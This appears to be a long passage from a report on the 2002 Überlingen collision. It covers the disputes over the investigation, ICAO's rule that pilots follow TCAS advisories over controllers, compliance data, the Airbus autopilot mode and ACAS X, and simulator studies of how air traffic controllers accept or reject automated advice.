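The investigators interviewed the controller four times. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in February 2004, before these conclusions were published that May.

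Three of the states involved in the investigation objected to parts of the report, and the BFU published their statements without comment. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, thought the conclusions put too much weight on individuals when "the environment in which they were placed conspired against them". It asked why managers who knew about the maintenance had not kept both controllers at work that night. It also wanted the conclusions to cover teamwork in the Tupolev, because the crew had seen the Boeing well before the first advisory and had not agreed on what to do.

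Russia argued that the Tupolev's crew could not follow the climb advisory because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them the other aircraft was above them. This fairly describes the situation from about 21:35:15. But when the advisory first sounded, the Tupolev was still within about 50 feet of its cruising altitude, and the controller did not give the other jet's altitude until 17 seconds later.

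Russia also argued that the Boeing's crew could have avoided the collision, because they were on the same frequency and could hear the controller tell the Tupolev to descend. But only the captain could hear the call at first, and his own TCAS advisory sounded during its last second. To act on what he heard, he would have had to stop following TCAS on a guess that the other crew was disobeying it.

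Switzerland wanted to add a third immediate cause, that the Tupolev had descended below the 35,000 feet the controller assigned. It passed through that altitude at about 1,900 feet a minute and hit the Boeing 110 feet lower. If it had leveled off and nothing else had changed, the jets might have missed each other by about 110 feet. The Swiss point is correct, but such a narrow miss would have been luck. The BFU thought the crew had taken the instruction as an urgent order to avoid a collision, which would explain why they were descending too fast to level off in time.

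### What the Glasgow review found on the ground

The official causes leave out the maintenance, the missing visual alert and the telephones. The BFU regarded the conflict alert as an extra layer of safety that controllers must be able to work without, and it considered the fallback radar good enough for safe operation. Both judgments are defensible, but the BFU also said the visual alert would have given the controller ample time to prevent the loss of separation.

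Chris Johnson of the University of Glasgow examined this gap for EUROCONTROL in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004). He compared the BFU's 19 recommendations with the causes it had named, and built a longer timeline starting when the controllers came on duty at 17:50. He then charted events and the conditions behind them to ask whether the accident would have happened without each one.

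Most of the recommendations matched a cause, and a few concerned problems with the investigation itself, such as poor recordings. Two important ones had no matching cause. The BFU asked the Swiss regulator to improve planning and information for maintenance work, and to ensure that incoming calls switched automatically to the backup when the main telephone system was off. Johnson suggested that the BFU recommended these changes without fully analyzing the problems behind them.

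He mainly criticized the BFU for offering little guidance on how to assess the risks of such work beforehand. Even its maintenance recommendation did not explicitly mention a risk assessment. He also came to think his timeline started too late, because the important decisions began with the planning of the upgrade.

The body of the BFU's report supports much of this criticism. In October 2001 the Swiss company had adopted a safety policy that required staff to assess how changes to its systems would affect safety. It had a risk manager, but nobody told his department about the work, so he could not assess it. An assessment would have had to consider what one controller could do without a visual alert or a reliable telephone, and the obvious precaution was to keep the second controller in the room.

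Johnson agreed with the BFU that the company's written safety principles were sound. He thought the Swiss organizations lacked the people and experience to apply them, and had missed the chance to learn from two earlier incidents that resembled the events before the collision. The BFU reported two such incidents at Zurich in which a controller had been working alone. The center had defended the practice as common elsewhere, and nobody had objectively assessed the risk.

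### Whether a human wrongly overrode a machine

TCAS was working and gave the instructor a clear instruction, and a colleague reminded him of it twice. He did the opposite, which the manual prohibited. Everyone would almost certainly have lived if he had obeyed TCAS, so on these facts his override was an error.

The instructor had to choose between TCAS and a controller, not between TCAS and his own judgment, and his manual gave him grounds for choosing the controller. The controller had spoken first, had mentioned the other aircraft, and could be expected to know more about the traffic than anyone in the cockpit. In fact TCAS had better information than the controller about what the Boeing was doing, but the instructor had no way of knowing that. The controller did not override TCAS either, because he never knew that it had issued an instruction.

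The Tupolev would also have been safe if it had ignored both instructions and stayed level, because the Boeing's standard descent would have taken it about 775 feet below the Tupolev. A rule against maneuvering opposite to an advisory would therefore have prevented this accident, even if it had left crews free to decline the advisory. The Tupolev's crew had such a rule, but it was buried among passages that suggested the opposite.

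### Whether anyone still had usable authority

Another reading of the accident is that the organization had left no human able to exercise authority. The Zurich controller had the formal power to separate the jets, and for several minutes before 21:33:49 he could have done so with one short instruction. His radio worked, his radar showed both aircraft at the same altitude, and his colleagues considered him competent.

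The BFU wrote that the controller could generally have handled three aircraft safely, but also that he was not in a position to carry out all the tasks he had taken on. These statements are compatible if the traffic was manageable but the extra duties, the second workstation and the telephones were not. He contributed to that situation by letting his colleague leave and not reading the announcements. He had also not been trained to manage a team under pressure, and Zurich did not regularly train its controllers in the fallback mode.

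After 21:34:56 the controller could hardly use his authority, because he did not know about the advisories and his display did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. The BFU doubted that he could have worked out a safe instruction in the time left even if he had realized that both jets were descending.

The instructor in the Tupolev could still have changed the outcome, because he had a working aircraft and about half a minute. The failures in Zurich explain why the jets came close enough to trigger TCAS, but they do not fully explain why the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what TCAS instructed.

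The claim fits the controllers in Karlsruhe much better. They knew about the danger before anyone in Zurich did, but they were not responsible for the jets. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, although investigators could not establish whether either crew was listening to it. The BFU thought a broadcast would have caused confusion and very probably would not have prevented the collision. The rules also required them to coordinate any such step with the controller responsible for the flights, whom they could not reach.

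## Rules and designs that settled whose instruction pilots follow, 2003 to 2026

ICAO began to strengthen its rules long before the BFU finished investigating the Überlingen collision. *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, ICAO's letter of August 30, 2002, urged governments to ensure that pilots followed resolution advisories even when a controller instructed otherwise. The letter relied on the Japanese report on the 2001 near-collision and mentioned the German investigation only as ongoing. Governments widely supported changing the procedures themselves, and ICAO approved the change, effective from 2003.

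### The rule and its exceptions

Under ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment*, a crew that receives a resolution advisory must:

- follow it immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft;
- follow it even if a controller has told them to maneuver differently;
- not maneuver in the opposite direction;
- tell the controller as soon as their workload allows, and say which way they are departing from their clearance;
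- return promptly to the clearance when the conflict is over, and report that too.

Even before the collision, controllers had a duty not to redirect the aircraft between those two reports. IATA, the airlines' trade association, restated this duty in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance written with EUROCONTROL. The guidance adds that the controller should acknowledge the report.

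The main exception is danger to the aircraft itself. Warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take precedence over TCAS. An aircraft near its maximum altitude may be unable to climb as fast as an advisory requires, but that doesn't justify descending. OPSGROUP's *TCAS Trouble*, advice from a pilots' information service, recommends following the advisory as closely as the aircraft can, even if that only means holding its altitude.

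ICAO makes no exception to following an advisory for crews who see the other aircraft, and warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. US rules are looser. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) reports that US crews may still decline an advisory because they see the other aircraft.

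ICAO also kept its older clause on the captain's judgment and authority, and made all the new procedures subject to it. Read strictly, this means even the ban on maneuvering opposite to an advisory is subject to the captain's judgment. The European operating rule, quoted in *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA*, is stricter. It requires that the crew's response "never be in a sense opposite" to the advisory, and the advisory overrides only the vertical part of a controller's instruction. A crew told to turn left and descend while TCAS calls for a climb can therefore turn left and climb.

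### Why ICAO chose a fixed order

To decide case by case whether to follow the controller or TCAS, a crew would have to know which had better information about the other aircraft. They have about five seconds to begin the maneuver and no way to find out. ICAO said it preferred TCAS because the controller may not know about the advisory and may contradict it by accident. Another reason, according to safety advice reported by FlightGlobal, is that a controller's radar updates more slowly than TCAS and is less accurate when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

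A fixed order also lets each crew count on the other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and both crews responded. Much of that extra protection is lost if one crew follows its own judgment instead, however sensible that seems from its cockpit.

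One objection to obeying advisories is that many are unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of American radar data in which 51 percent of advisories came when the aircraft were already 500 feet apart vertically, the standard distance between flights under instrument rules and those under visual rules. Another 12 percent came during approaches to parallel runways, where a climb means abandoning the landing. The reply is that a crew can't reliably pick out the unnecessary advisories in time, and obeying one usually disrupts the flight little. OPSGROUP puts the typical change of altitude at less than 500 feet.

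The objection that controllers sometimes have information TCAS lacks is harder to answer. For example, TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, but once a crew has reported an advisory, a controller who sees such an aircraft on radar can do no more than tell the crew about it. ICAO in effect accepted some errors of this kind to prevent two crews from following incompatible plans.

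The rule also does nothing to stop the contradictory instruction, because a controller who hasn't heard about the advisory will keep talking.

### Two faults that version 7.1 corrected

The next version of the software, TCAS 7.1, replaced an instruction that crews misunderstood. Suppose a jet is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute toward an altitude 1,000 feet below another jet. Version 7.0 might have announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" and shown a limit of 1,000 feet a minute. The phrase always meant that the crew should climb or descend more slowly, but it didn't specify whether to increase or reduce vertical speed, and some crews climbed or descended faster toward the other aircraft. Version 7.1 announces "Level off, level off" instead, and the required vertical speed is always zero.

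The other fault was the 100-foot condition that kept TCAS from reversing its advisories at Überlingen. Version 7.1 monitors whether each aircraft is following its advisory. If one is not, and the two are still converging, it reverses the advisory for the crew that has been obeying, which at Überlingen was the Boeing crew.

A reversal requires a crew that is following its advisory to change direction with only seconds left, and crews may not manage it. In the European data described below, TCAS strengthened or reversed about 30 advisories. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) classed half of the responses as too weak or opposite to the advisory, though it used a strict test and had few cases.

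New software also takes a long time to reach every aircraft. Londner and Moss used American recordings that began in 2008, and about 37 percent of them were still in the data format of version 6.04a, the software of the 1990s.

### How often crews comply

An aircraft's transponder sends details of each advisory to ground radar stations, so researchers can compare the instruction with what the aircraft did. Michalski and Drozdowski made this comparison for EUROCONTROL in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), using 12 months of recordings from the busy core of European airspace. They assessed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. In an earlier article, they reported a rate of one advisory per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

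The responses were judged in two ways. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed after 8 seconds, and again after 12. Method B checks whether the aircraft is changing its vertical speed as quickly as TCAS expects, which means starting within 5 seconds and then accelerating at 0.25 g, or about 480 feet per minute each second.

The choice of method matters a great deal. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells it to descend. Its crew responds exactly as expected, starting after five seconds. Three seconds later the vertical speed is

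2,000 − (3 × 480) = 560 feet a minute,

so the aircraft is still climbing. Method A counts this response as opposite, and method B counts it as correct.

| Source | What counted as following the advisory | Followed | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michalski and Drozdowski, method A | Required vertical speed reached after 8 seconds | 38% | 34% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, method B | Expected change under way after 8 seconds | 55% | 1% |
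| Londner and Moss | At least 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds | 56% | Not given |

The method A figures come from *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary. It does not settle which method is better, but the 34 percent surely includes many crews who were partway through a correct maneuver. Drozdowski and Michalski had reported in 2020 that crews flew about 40 percent of "level off" advisories the wrong way, which would have meant the new wording had failed. Under method B, crews flew only one of 759 "level off" advisories the wrong way.

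By the same method, another 31 percent of crews responded in the right direction but too weakly, 4 percent responded too strongly, and 9 percent did not measurably respond. In all, about 90 percent moved in the right direction. Crews seem to observe the ban on opposite maneuvers much better than the duty to respond promptly and fully. Nobody has comparable figures from before 2003, so the data can't show how much of this is due to the rule.

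The averages hide a poor response among crews in level flight. Of 38 such crews told to climb or descend, 24 showed no response after eight seconds. The sample is small, but doing nothing is dangerous when two jets are cruising at the same altitude. Londner and Moss found a similar weakness in 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016. Only 29 percent of crews complied when an advisory required them to reverse a climb or descent.

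Neither set of radar data records why crews didn't comply. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, and EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports that they had not followed 15 percent of advisories. The most common reason, in 45 percent of those cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The compliance rate is much higher in pilots' recollections than in radar data, perhaps because pilots who responded late or weakly still remember following the advisory.

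Some aircraft get no resolution advisories for pilots to follow. According to the SKYbrary summary, an average of 122 flights a day in core European airspace operated with TCAS out of service, and about 50 aircraft a day flew with it set to give only traffic advisories.

### Showing advisories on the controller's screen

If radar stations can record an advisory, a computer can display it to the controller, who would no longer have to wait for a busy crew to report it. In 2003, ICAO listed this as a question to study, and Japan was already planning such a display.

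At Überlingen, the controller finished his first instruction as the advisories began, so a display could not have prevented it, but it might have stopped him from repeating the instruction seven seconds later. Drozdowski and Michalski found that a message could reach the ground system up to three seconds after the event. With a similar delay, he would have had about four seconds to notice two new symbols, understand them and decide not to repeat the instruction. He might have done so, but it would have been unwise to rely on it. The display would have been more useful afterward, when he believed that the Boeing was level.

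False or garbled messages are another difficulty. Michalski and Drozdowski discarded messages that were very brief, corrupted or inconsistent before analyzing the rest. A live display would have to do the same within seconds, or it would cause more nuisance alerts.

It is harder to decide what the controller should do on seeing an advisory. The controller learns from a pilot's report that the crew is maneuvering, but a symbol shows only that TCAS has told them to. If controllers had to stop instructing an aircraft as soon as the symbol appeared, they would also stop instructing the roughly one crew in ten that, by method B, isn't responding or is going the wrong way. If they had to continue until the pilot reported, they would know about the advisory but still be responsible for separating an aircraft that was about to leave its altitude. Showing the advisory for information only avoids changing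 the rule, but controllers must then decide for themselves whether to keep instructing the aircraft.

### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus dealt with weak and late responses by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. On most other aircraft, crews fly the maneuver by hand. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes how its system works:

1. A traffic advisory arms the TCAS mode, and the cockpit display shows that it is armed.
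2. A resolution advisory engages the mode. The autopilot flies to a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the range that TCAS allows.
3. When the conflict is over, the autopilot heads back toward the altitude the crew had originally selected, at 1,000 feet a minute.

The pilot can leave the autopilot on and watch the vertical speed, fly by hand with the same guidance on the display, or return to the ordinary manual procedure at any time. If the autopilot doesn't hold the commanded vertical speed, IATA's guidance requires the pilot to disconnect it and take over.

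This moves the last stage of TCAS to level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where the machine acts unless the person stops it. If a surprised crew does nothing, the aircraft will now follow the advisory. The pilot can still intervene, but has only a few seconds to do so and will rarely have practised it on a real flight.

In an Airbus analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews kept the autopilot on in 91 percent of resolution advisories. Airbus takes this as proof of the crews' confidence. The figure doesn't measure how well the maneuvers worked, and it probably comes from a small number of advisories. If the flights averaged eight hours, the European rate per flight hour would produce about 160. Airbus also reports that the function was active on just over 30 percent of its A320-family and A330 aircraft, although many others had the necessary equipment. Pilots who change aircraft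 therefore have to know both procedures.

Airbus also developed a function that prevents some advisories. TCAS cannot detect that a climbing aircraft is about to level off, which is why "level off" advisories made up about two-thirds of the European total. When a traffic advisory sounds as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, the function makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent early enough that TCAS usually doesn't need to issue an instruction.

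Automatic responses to TCAS advisories carry a security risk. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) points out that nothing authenticates the transponder signals TCAS depends on, so an attacker could send false ones. It warns that an autopilot acting on false data could oscillate dangerously or leave the crew unsure of its mode. A crew following the precedence rule and flying by hand would also obey a false advisory, but might respond more slowly or notice that something was wrong.

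### How ACAS X calculates its advisories

TCAS chooses its advisories using many if-then rules. According to Katz and colleagues, a small change to one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, which made nuisance alerts very difficult to reduce. In the early 2010s the FAA began supporting a successor, ACAS X, whose designers specify what they want to avoid and let a computer work out the best response to each situation. ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS, gives pilots the same set of vertical advisories.

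The calculation takes place long before any flight:

1. Designers describe an encounter by five quantities: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated, and the previous advisory. They divide the possible values into a finite number of states.
2. They assign a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.
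3. They estimate how likely each state is to lead to each other state. The model allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for pilots who take varying times to respond.
4. The computer starts at the moment of a possible collision, where the outcome is known, and works backward through time. For each state and advisory it calculates

 expected cost = immediate cost + Σ (probability of next state × lowest expected cost from that state).

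5. It stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X looks up the cost of each advisory, averages it over the positions the other aircraft might be in, and chooses the cheapest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACAS X assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 100 to an advisory. If the risk of collision is 0.5 percent without an advisory and 0.1 percent with a climb, the expected penalty is 50 for staying silent and 100 + 10 = 110 for advising a climb, so ACAS X waits. A few seconds later, the risks are 3 percent and 0.2 percent. The expected penalties are now 300 and 120, so it issues the advisory.

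This method can produce behavior that nobody wrote as a rule. For example, if the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the best choice may be to wait until it is clear whether that aircraft will pass above or below. The method also turns the designers' judgment about how many unnecessary advisories are worth one prevented collision into a number they can debate and adjust.

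Nobody can check a huge table of costs by reading it, so confidence in ACAS X depends on flight tests and on simulations of very many encounters, which need a realistic model of pilots. Londner and Moss ran almost four million simulated encounters with TCAS and found that giving every crew the same average chance of complying underestimated the risk of collision, because real crews are least likely to comply in particular kinds of encounter.

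ACAS X coordinates with other aircraft as TCAS does, so the two systems can work together while airlines switch. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address selects a vertical direction first and sends the other aircraft a message such as "do not climb." The order of precedence between pilots and controllers stays the same.

### What American investigators recommended in 2026

After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB recommended that the FAA require ACAS X, first on all newly built aircraft that are currently required to carry TCAS and then on existing ones. It also recommended that the FAA require ACAS Xr, a version for helicopters, on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports once the standards body RTCA finishes the technical standard.

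The NTSB also asked the FAA to study whether ACAS Xa could safely issue traffic and resolution advisories at lower altitudes and, if so, to require the change. According to the training material attached to ICAO's 2002 letter, TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground and no spoken alerts below about 500. The rule that pilots follow TCAS therefore cannot help below about 1,000 feet, where there is no resolution advisory to follow. Lower limits would protect aircraft during more of each approach, but they could also cause more unnecessary advisories when crews are busy landing and have little room to descend.

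The NTSB also wanted traffic advisories to help pilots know where to look. The voice would give the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it was climbing or descending, instead of just saying "Traffic, traffic."

Congress considered a response, the ALERT Act. In its analysis of the bill, the NTSB objected that a committee of industry and labor representatives, on which it had no seat, would recommend which aircraft should carry ACAS Xa. The bill required a study of lower altitude limits, but the committee only had to consider the results. The bill also left the deadlines for fitting ACAS Xr to civil helicopters to a second committee, and exempted military aircraft.

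## Experiments on when controllers accept, reject or miss errors in automated advice

Accident reports and alert records show only what controllers did with the equipment they had, so researchers use simulators to find out what controllers would do with a better tool, a worse one or none. In a simulator, researchers can give every controller the same traffic and change only the controller's role or the accuracy of the advice. Many of these experiments grew out of Free Flight, a 1990s plan under which pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, while controllers watched and stepped in only when necessary.

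### Watching traffic instead of controlling it

Endsley and Rodgers (1997), in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload in a Passive Air Traffic Control Task*, measured how much controllers take in when they only watch. Twenty controllers at the Atlanta en route center watched replays of real losses of separation from the airspace they were certified to work. Each of the 14 replays began ten minutes before the error. The researchers blanked the screen two minutes before the error and again when it happened, and asked the controllers to mark every aircraft they knew of on an empty map.

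On average there were 13 aircraft on the screen, and the controllers marked 67 percent of them. They gave the right altitude, to within 300 feet, for 60 percent of the aircraft they marked, so they knew the altitude of roughly

0.67 × 0.60 ≈ 40 percent

of the traffic. But they named 86 percent of the pairs that had lost separation or were about to, and this share did not fall as the traffic grew. They seem to have kept track of the danger at the expense of nearly everything else.

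The 86 percent probably overstates how well the controllers spotted conflicts, because the researchers did not count pairs that a controller named wrongly and the question told the controllers to look for conflicts. The low scores for altitude and speed may understate the controllers' awareness, since a controller has little reason to memorize a number that is always on the display. Nobody in the study controlled the traffic, so it can't show whether watching made the controllers' knowledge worse.

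*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999), an FAA study, compared controlling traffic with monitoring it. Sixteen controllers from 12 centers each worked four half-hour scenarios in an invented sector, doing each task once in light traffic and once in heavy traffic. When they monitored, the aircraft avoided one another and handoffs were automatic. The researchers left the display on, telephoned the controller with questions such as which of two aircraft was higher, and timed the answers.

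Controllers who were monitoring heavy traffic took about twice as long to answer questions about the present situation as they did in the other three conditions. They picked up the telephone sooner than when they were controlling the same amount of traffic, and rated their workload lower, so being busy doesn't explain the delay. Yet they rated their awareness of the traffic as highly when monitoring as when controlling. This matters for override because people who don't realize they have lost track of the traffic have no reason to look harder. The loss was not general, because the controllers showed no such delay on questions about what would happen next.

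*Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, an online research summary, describes a 2001 experiment in which Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested whether controllers notice conflicts later when they only monitor traffic than when they control it. The controllers, 14 or 18 of them depending on the account, either controlled simulated traffic or just clicked a button when they saw a conflict coming. They missed 15 percent of conflicts in moderate traffic, which averaged 11 aircraft, and 65 percent in heavy traffic, which averaged 17. Their role made no significant difference to how many conflicts they missed, but they noticed the rest an average of 251 seconds ahead when controlling and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring.

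Nearly all of that difference came from heavy traffic, where monitors were 118 seconds later. If the averages give both traffic levels equal weight, the difference in moderate traffic was

(2 × 54) − 118 = −10 seconds,

so monitors were, if anything, slightly earlier there. A delay of 118 seconds is very long in air traffic control. A controller who would have spotted the two head-on jets four minutes before they met would instead spot them about two minutes before, with roughly a minute left to act. The exact figure is uncertain, because controllers missed so many conflicts in heavy traffic that it probably rests on few detections. They were also unused to airspace without fixed routes, and practice might shorten the delay.

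A 1989 study in the FAA's *Office of Aerospace Medicine Technical Reports* found that people were no less alert, and no worse at finding conflicts, when a computer was looking for conflicts too. This seems to contradict the later experiments, but those tested the effect of taking control away from people. The 1989 study gave an aid to people who were already only monitoring.

### Aids that miss conflicts

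The planners of Free Flight expected software to help controllers find conflicts. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave such an aid to experienced, fully qualified controllers in a Free Flight simulation. When it worked reliably, they performed better and had a lower mental workload. In a second experiment, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. The most likely explanation is that they relied on the aid and searched less carefully.

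An aid can improve a controller's overall results and still make the controller worse at catching its failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers working by hand find 80 percent of conflicts. With the aid, they deal with 95 percent of the conflicts it flags but find only half of those it misses. If r is the share of conflicts that the aid flags, they do equally well with and without it when

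0.95r + 0.50(1 − r) = 0.80,

which gives r ≈ 67 percent. An aid that flags 99 percent of conflicts raises the controllers' total from 80 to about 95 percent. But they still find only half of the conflicts it misses, when they would have found 80 percent of them by hand.

*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) estimated from 12 earlier experiments with imperfect aids that an aid starts to help when about 65 percent of its answers are correct. That is close to the 70 percent threshold that an FAA team had cited for alerts in 2007, but the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent. The paper found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and its detection rate, its false alert rate or the share of its alerts that were real.

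The threshold is also hard to apply, because the accuracy of a conflict probe depends on whether one gives it credit for staying silent about safe pairs. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the software was right about 99 percent of them. If one leaves out the safe pairs that it correctly ignored, its score becomes

9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 0.1 + 99.9) ≈ 9 percent.

Rein and colleagues had the same difficulty with the FAA's conflict probe. The probe was above the whole confidence interval when they counted a large set of safe aircraft pairs, and below it when they counted none. Some safe pairs are so far apart that no controller would worry about them, so the researchers wanted working controllers to help decide which pairs should count.

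Misses and false alerts also lead people to make different mistakes. False alerts can make people less likely to act on alerts. If a system tends to miss things, people start checking the underlying data themselves, according to a review for the FAA by Ruskin and colleagues. The review cites an experiment on controllers by Ericka Rovira and Parasuraman (2010), in which both kinds of error seriously harmed performance. It also describes how false alerts can disrupt controllers' memory. Controllers constantly have to remember things to do later, such as turning an aircraft in two minutes, and an interruption can make them forget. A false alert about one pair of aircraft may therefore lead to a real error with another.

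### Putting warnings where controllers look

URET's warnings went to the data controller, which works less well when one person runs the sector alone. Rein and colleagues noted that a controller working alone is likely to look at the second display very little or not at all, especially when busy. The FAA therefore ran several simulations to test whether the warnings should appear on the main radar display, where any false ones would be harder to ignore.

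*Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) was meant to establish how accurate the probe had to be by varying its accuracy over 12 sessions with eight controllers. Technical faults kept the main settings the same throughout and left the probe less accurate than intended. The controllers still used it when it was on the radar display, and it improved their performance, but they didn't use it when it was only on the other display.

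The probe showed a red alert when it predicted a loss of separation, and a yellow alert when aircraft could lose separation if they strayed within the margin of error around their predicted paths. Controllers found the large number of yellow alerts distracting, though they still wanted some information about near-conflicts. The researchers expected a display with only red alerts to be useful and acceptable.

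The evidence that a better location improves performance is weaker than the evidence that controllers prefer it. *Separation Management (SepMan 2)* (Zingale, Willems and colleagues, 2012) tested several locations and formats with 18 controllers, 12 of them retired, and found no significant differences in performance, efficiency or safety. Radar controllers did view a larger share of the warnings when their display showed only the most imminent ones.

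The FAA also tested advice on how to resolve a conflict. *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (Hah, Willems and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation with twelve current controllers, in which software proposed a solution as soon as a controller began to enter a clearance. The controllers' workload did not change, and neither did the time or distance that aircraft flew in the sector. But they solved potential conflicts quickly with the tool, and most of their ratings favored it. They still had to watch for advice that broke the ordinary rules of the airspace, because the software could recommend an altitude that was wrong for an aircraft's direction of flight. The paper describes a controller taking steps to avoid such an altitude.

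### Controllers who disagreed with themselves

A controller may reject advice because it is bad, because it is unfamiliar or because it comes from a machine. Ordinary trials can't separate these reasons, since the software's solutions differ from the controller's own in many ways at once. Carl Westin, Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst separated them by presenting controllers with their own past decisions as the machine's advice. They were testing "strategic conformance", their term for the match between a tool's way of solving problems and its user's.

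Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes how the experiment worked:

1. Sixteen experienced controllers worked simulated traffic. Without knowing it, each of them met the same conflict four times.
2. The researchers identified each controller's usual way of solving that conflict and turned it into a scripted piece of advice.
3. In a later session the controller met the conflict again, and the supposed decision aid proposed a solution. Sometimes it was the controller's own, and sometimes it was a colleague's, which was different but also safe and workable.
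4. The controller accepted or rejected the advice and rated how far they agreed with it.

Software did not generate any of the solutions. The experiment also varied traffic difficulty and the aid's authority. The aid either acted only if the controller approved (level 5 on Sheridan's scale) or acted unless the controller vetoed it (level 6).

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than a colleague's, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. They still disagreed with their own solutions in 25 percent of cases. Poor advice is unlikely to explain this, because they had chosen those solutions themselves for the same conflict.

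One possible explanation is a prejudice against machines. To test it, Westin told five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a person and some from software. They slightly preferred the human adviser when they filled in a questionnaire, but they did not treat the advice differently in the simulation. This is very weak evidence that the source makes no difference. If one counts only which source each controller favored, all five would favor the same one by pure chance in

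2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

of such experiments, or about 6 percent. By the usual 5 percent standard, even a unanimous result would not have been significant.

The better explanation is that controllers don't always solve a conflict the same way. Westin compared the solutions that controllers had produced by hand when the same conflict was repeated in these experiments. Individual controllers were consistent in their broad choices, such as whether one aircraft should pass in front of or behind the other and whether to move one aircraft or both, but inconsistent about details such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right and by how much. A replayed solution could therefore match a controller's general approach but turn the aircraft in a direction the controller would not have chosen that day. Controllers also disagreed about how to solve the same conflict, so a tool with a single style will seem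 wrong to some users however good its solutions are.

### What an acceptance rate measures

Westin's results undermine developers' common assumption that a high acceptance rate shows trust and a low one shows distrust or poor advice. All the advice was workable, but how often controllers accepted it depended on its style. And if experienced controllers disagree with their own solutions a quarter of the time, a tool that imitated each controller as closely as this one would still fall well short of full acceptance.

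An acceptance rate also combines decisions about good advice with decisions about bad advice, which should be kept separate. Suppose 80 of a tool's 100 proposals are sound and the other 20 would cause a problem.

| Controller | Sound advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully, but often prefers another sound solution | 60 | 0 | 60% |
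| Accepts 60 percent of proposals without checking | 48 | 12 | 60% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100% |

The first two controllers have the same acceptance rate, although one rejects every bad proposal and the other accepts most of them. The third has the highest rate and is the most dangerous. To tell the controllers apart, researchers need to know which proposals were bad. This is easy in a simulator but difficult in live operations. The same problem affects Airbus's figure for how often pilots leave the autopilot on during TCAS advisories.

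Rejecting good advice can also do harm. Ruskin and colleagues cite research in which people second-guessed a highly reliable system so often that the two together did worse than the system would have alone. The harm depends on what the person does instead. In Westin's experiment, a controller who rejected a sound solution usually had another one available, so they might lose only a few seconds. But a pilot who rejects a TCAS advisory may counteract the other crew's maneuver.

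Designers could raise acceptance by building tools that imitate their users. Westin thought this might be most useful when controllers have yet to accept a new tool, but warned that such a tool could gain people's trust regardless of how well it performed. A controller who accepts familiar-looking advice faster has less time to notice when it is wrong. Westin also suggested that uniform behavior may be better than imitation on the flight deck, where the rules on TCAS already require uniformity.

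### Showing the controller why

The designers of AERA planned to let controllers ask for the reasons behind a solution. Explanations should help people reject bad advice and accept good advice that looks strange. Westin tested part of this idea with nine trainee controllers and two versions of a display called the Solution Space Diagram, which appeared when the controller selected an aircraft. The simpler version marked bands of headings. The more detailed version drew triangles that showed more about how the conflicting aircraft were related.

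The trainees understood the detailed display better. With it, they also more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed, or its speed and heading together. They accepted their own solutions slightly more often than a colleague's, and the extra detail did not change this.

That second result is hard to interpret because Westin had recorded the trainees' own solutions while they used the simpler display. The detailed display led them to solve conflicts in new ways, so the recorded solutions may no longer have matched what they would have done. The experiment still shows that a display can change what its users consider a good solution, so a designer who adds an explanation may also change the standard people use to judge the advice.

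Both versions showed the conflict itself, including which maneuvers were open to the aircraft. They didn't show a machine's reasoning, since no machine had done any. A view of the conflict may be a better basis for override than an explanation of the software's reasoning. Bainbridge had argued that people can only judge whether a computer's decision looks acceptable. A display of the available maneuvers makes that judgment easier, and it would still work if the software's account of its own reasoning were wrong. But it doesn't help controllers judge factors it leaves out, such as traffic in the next sector.

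### Taking over after a failure

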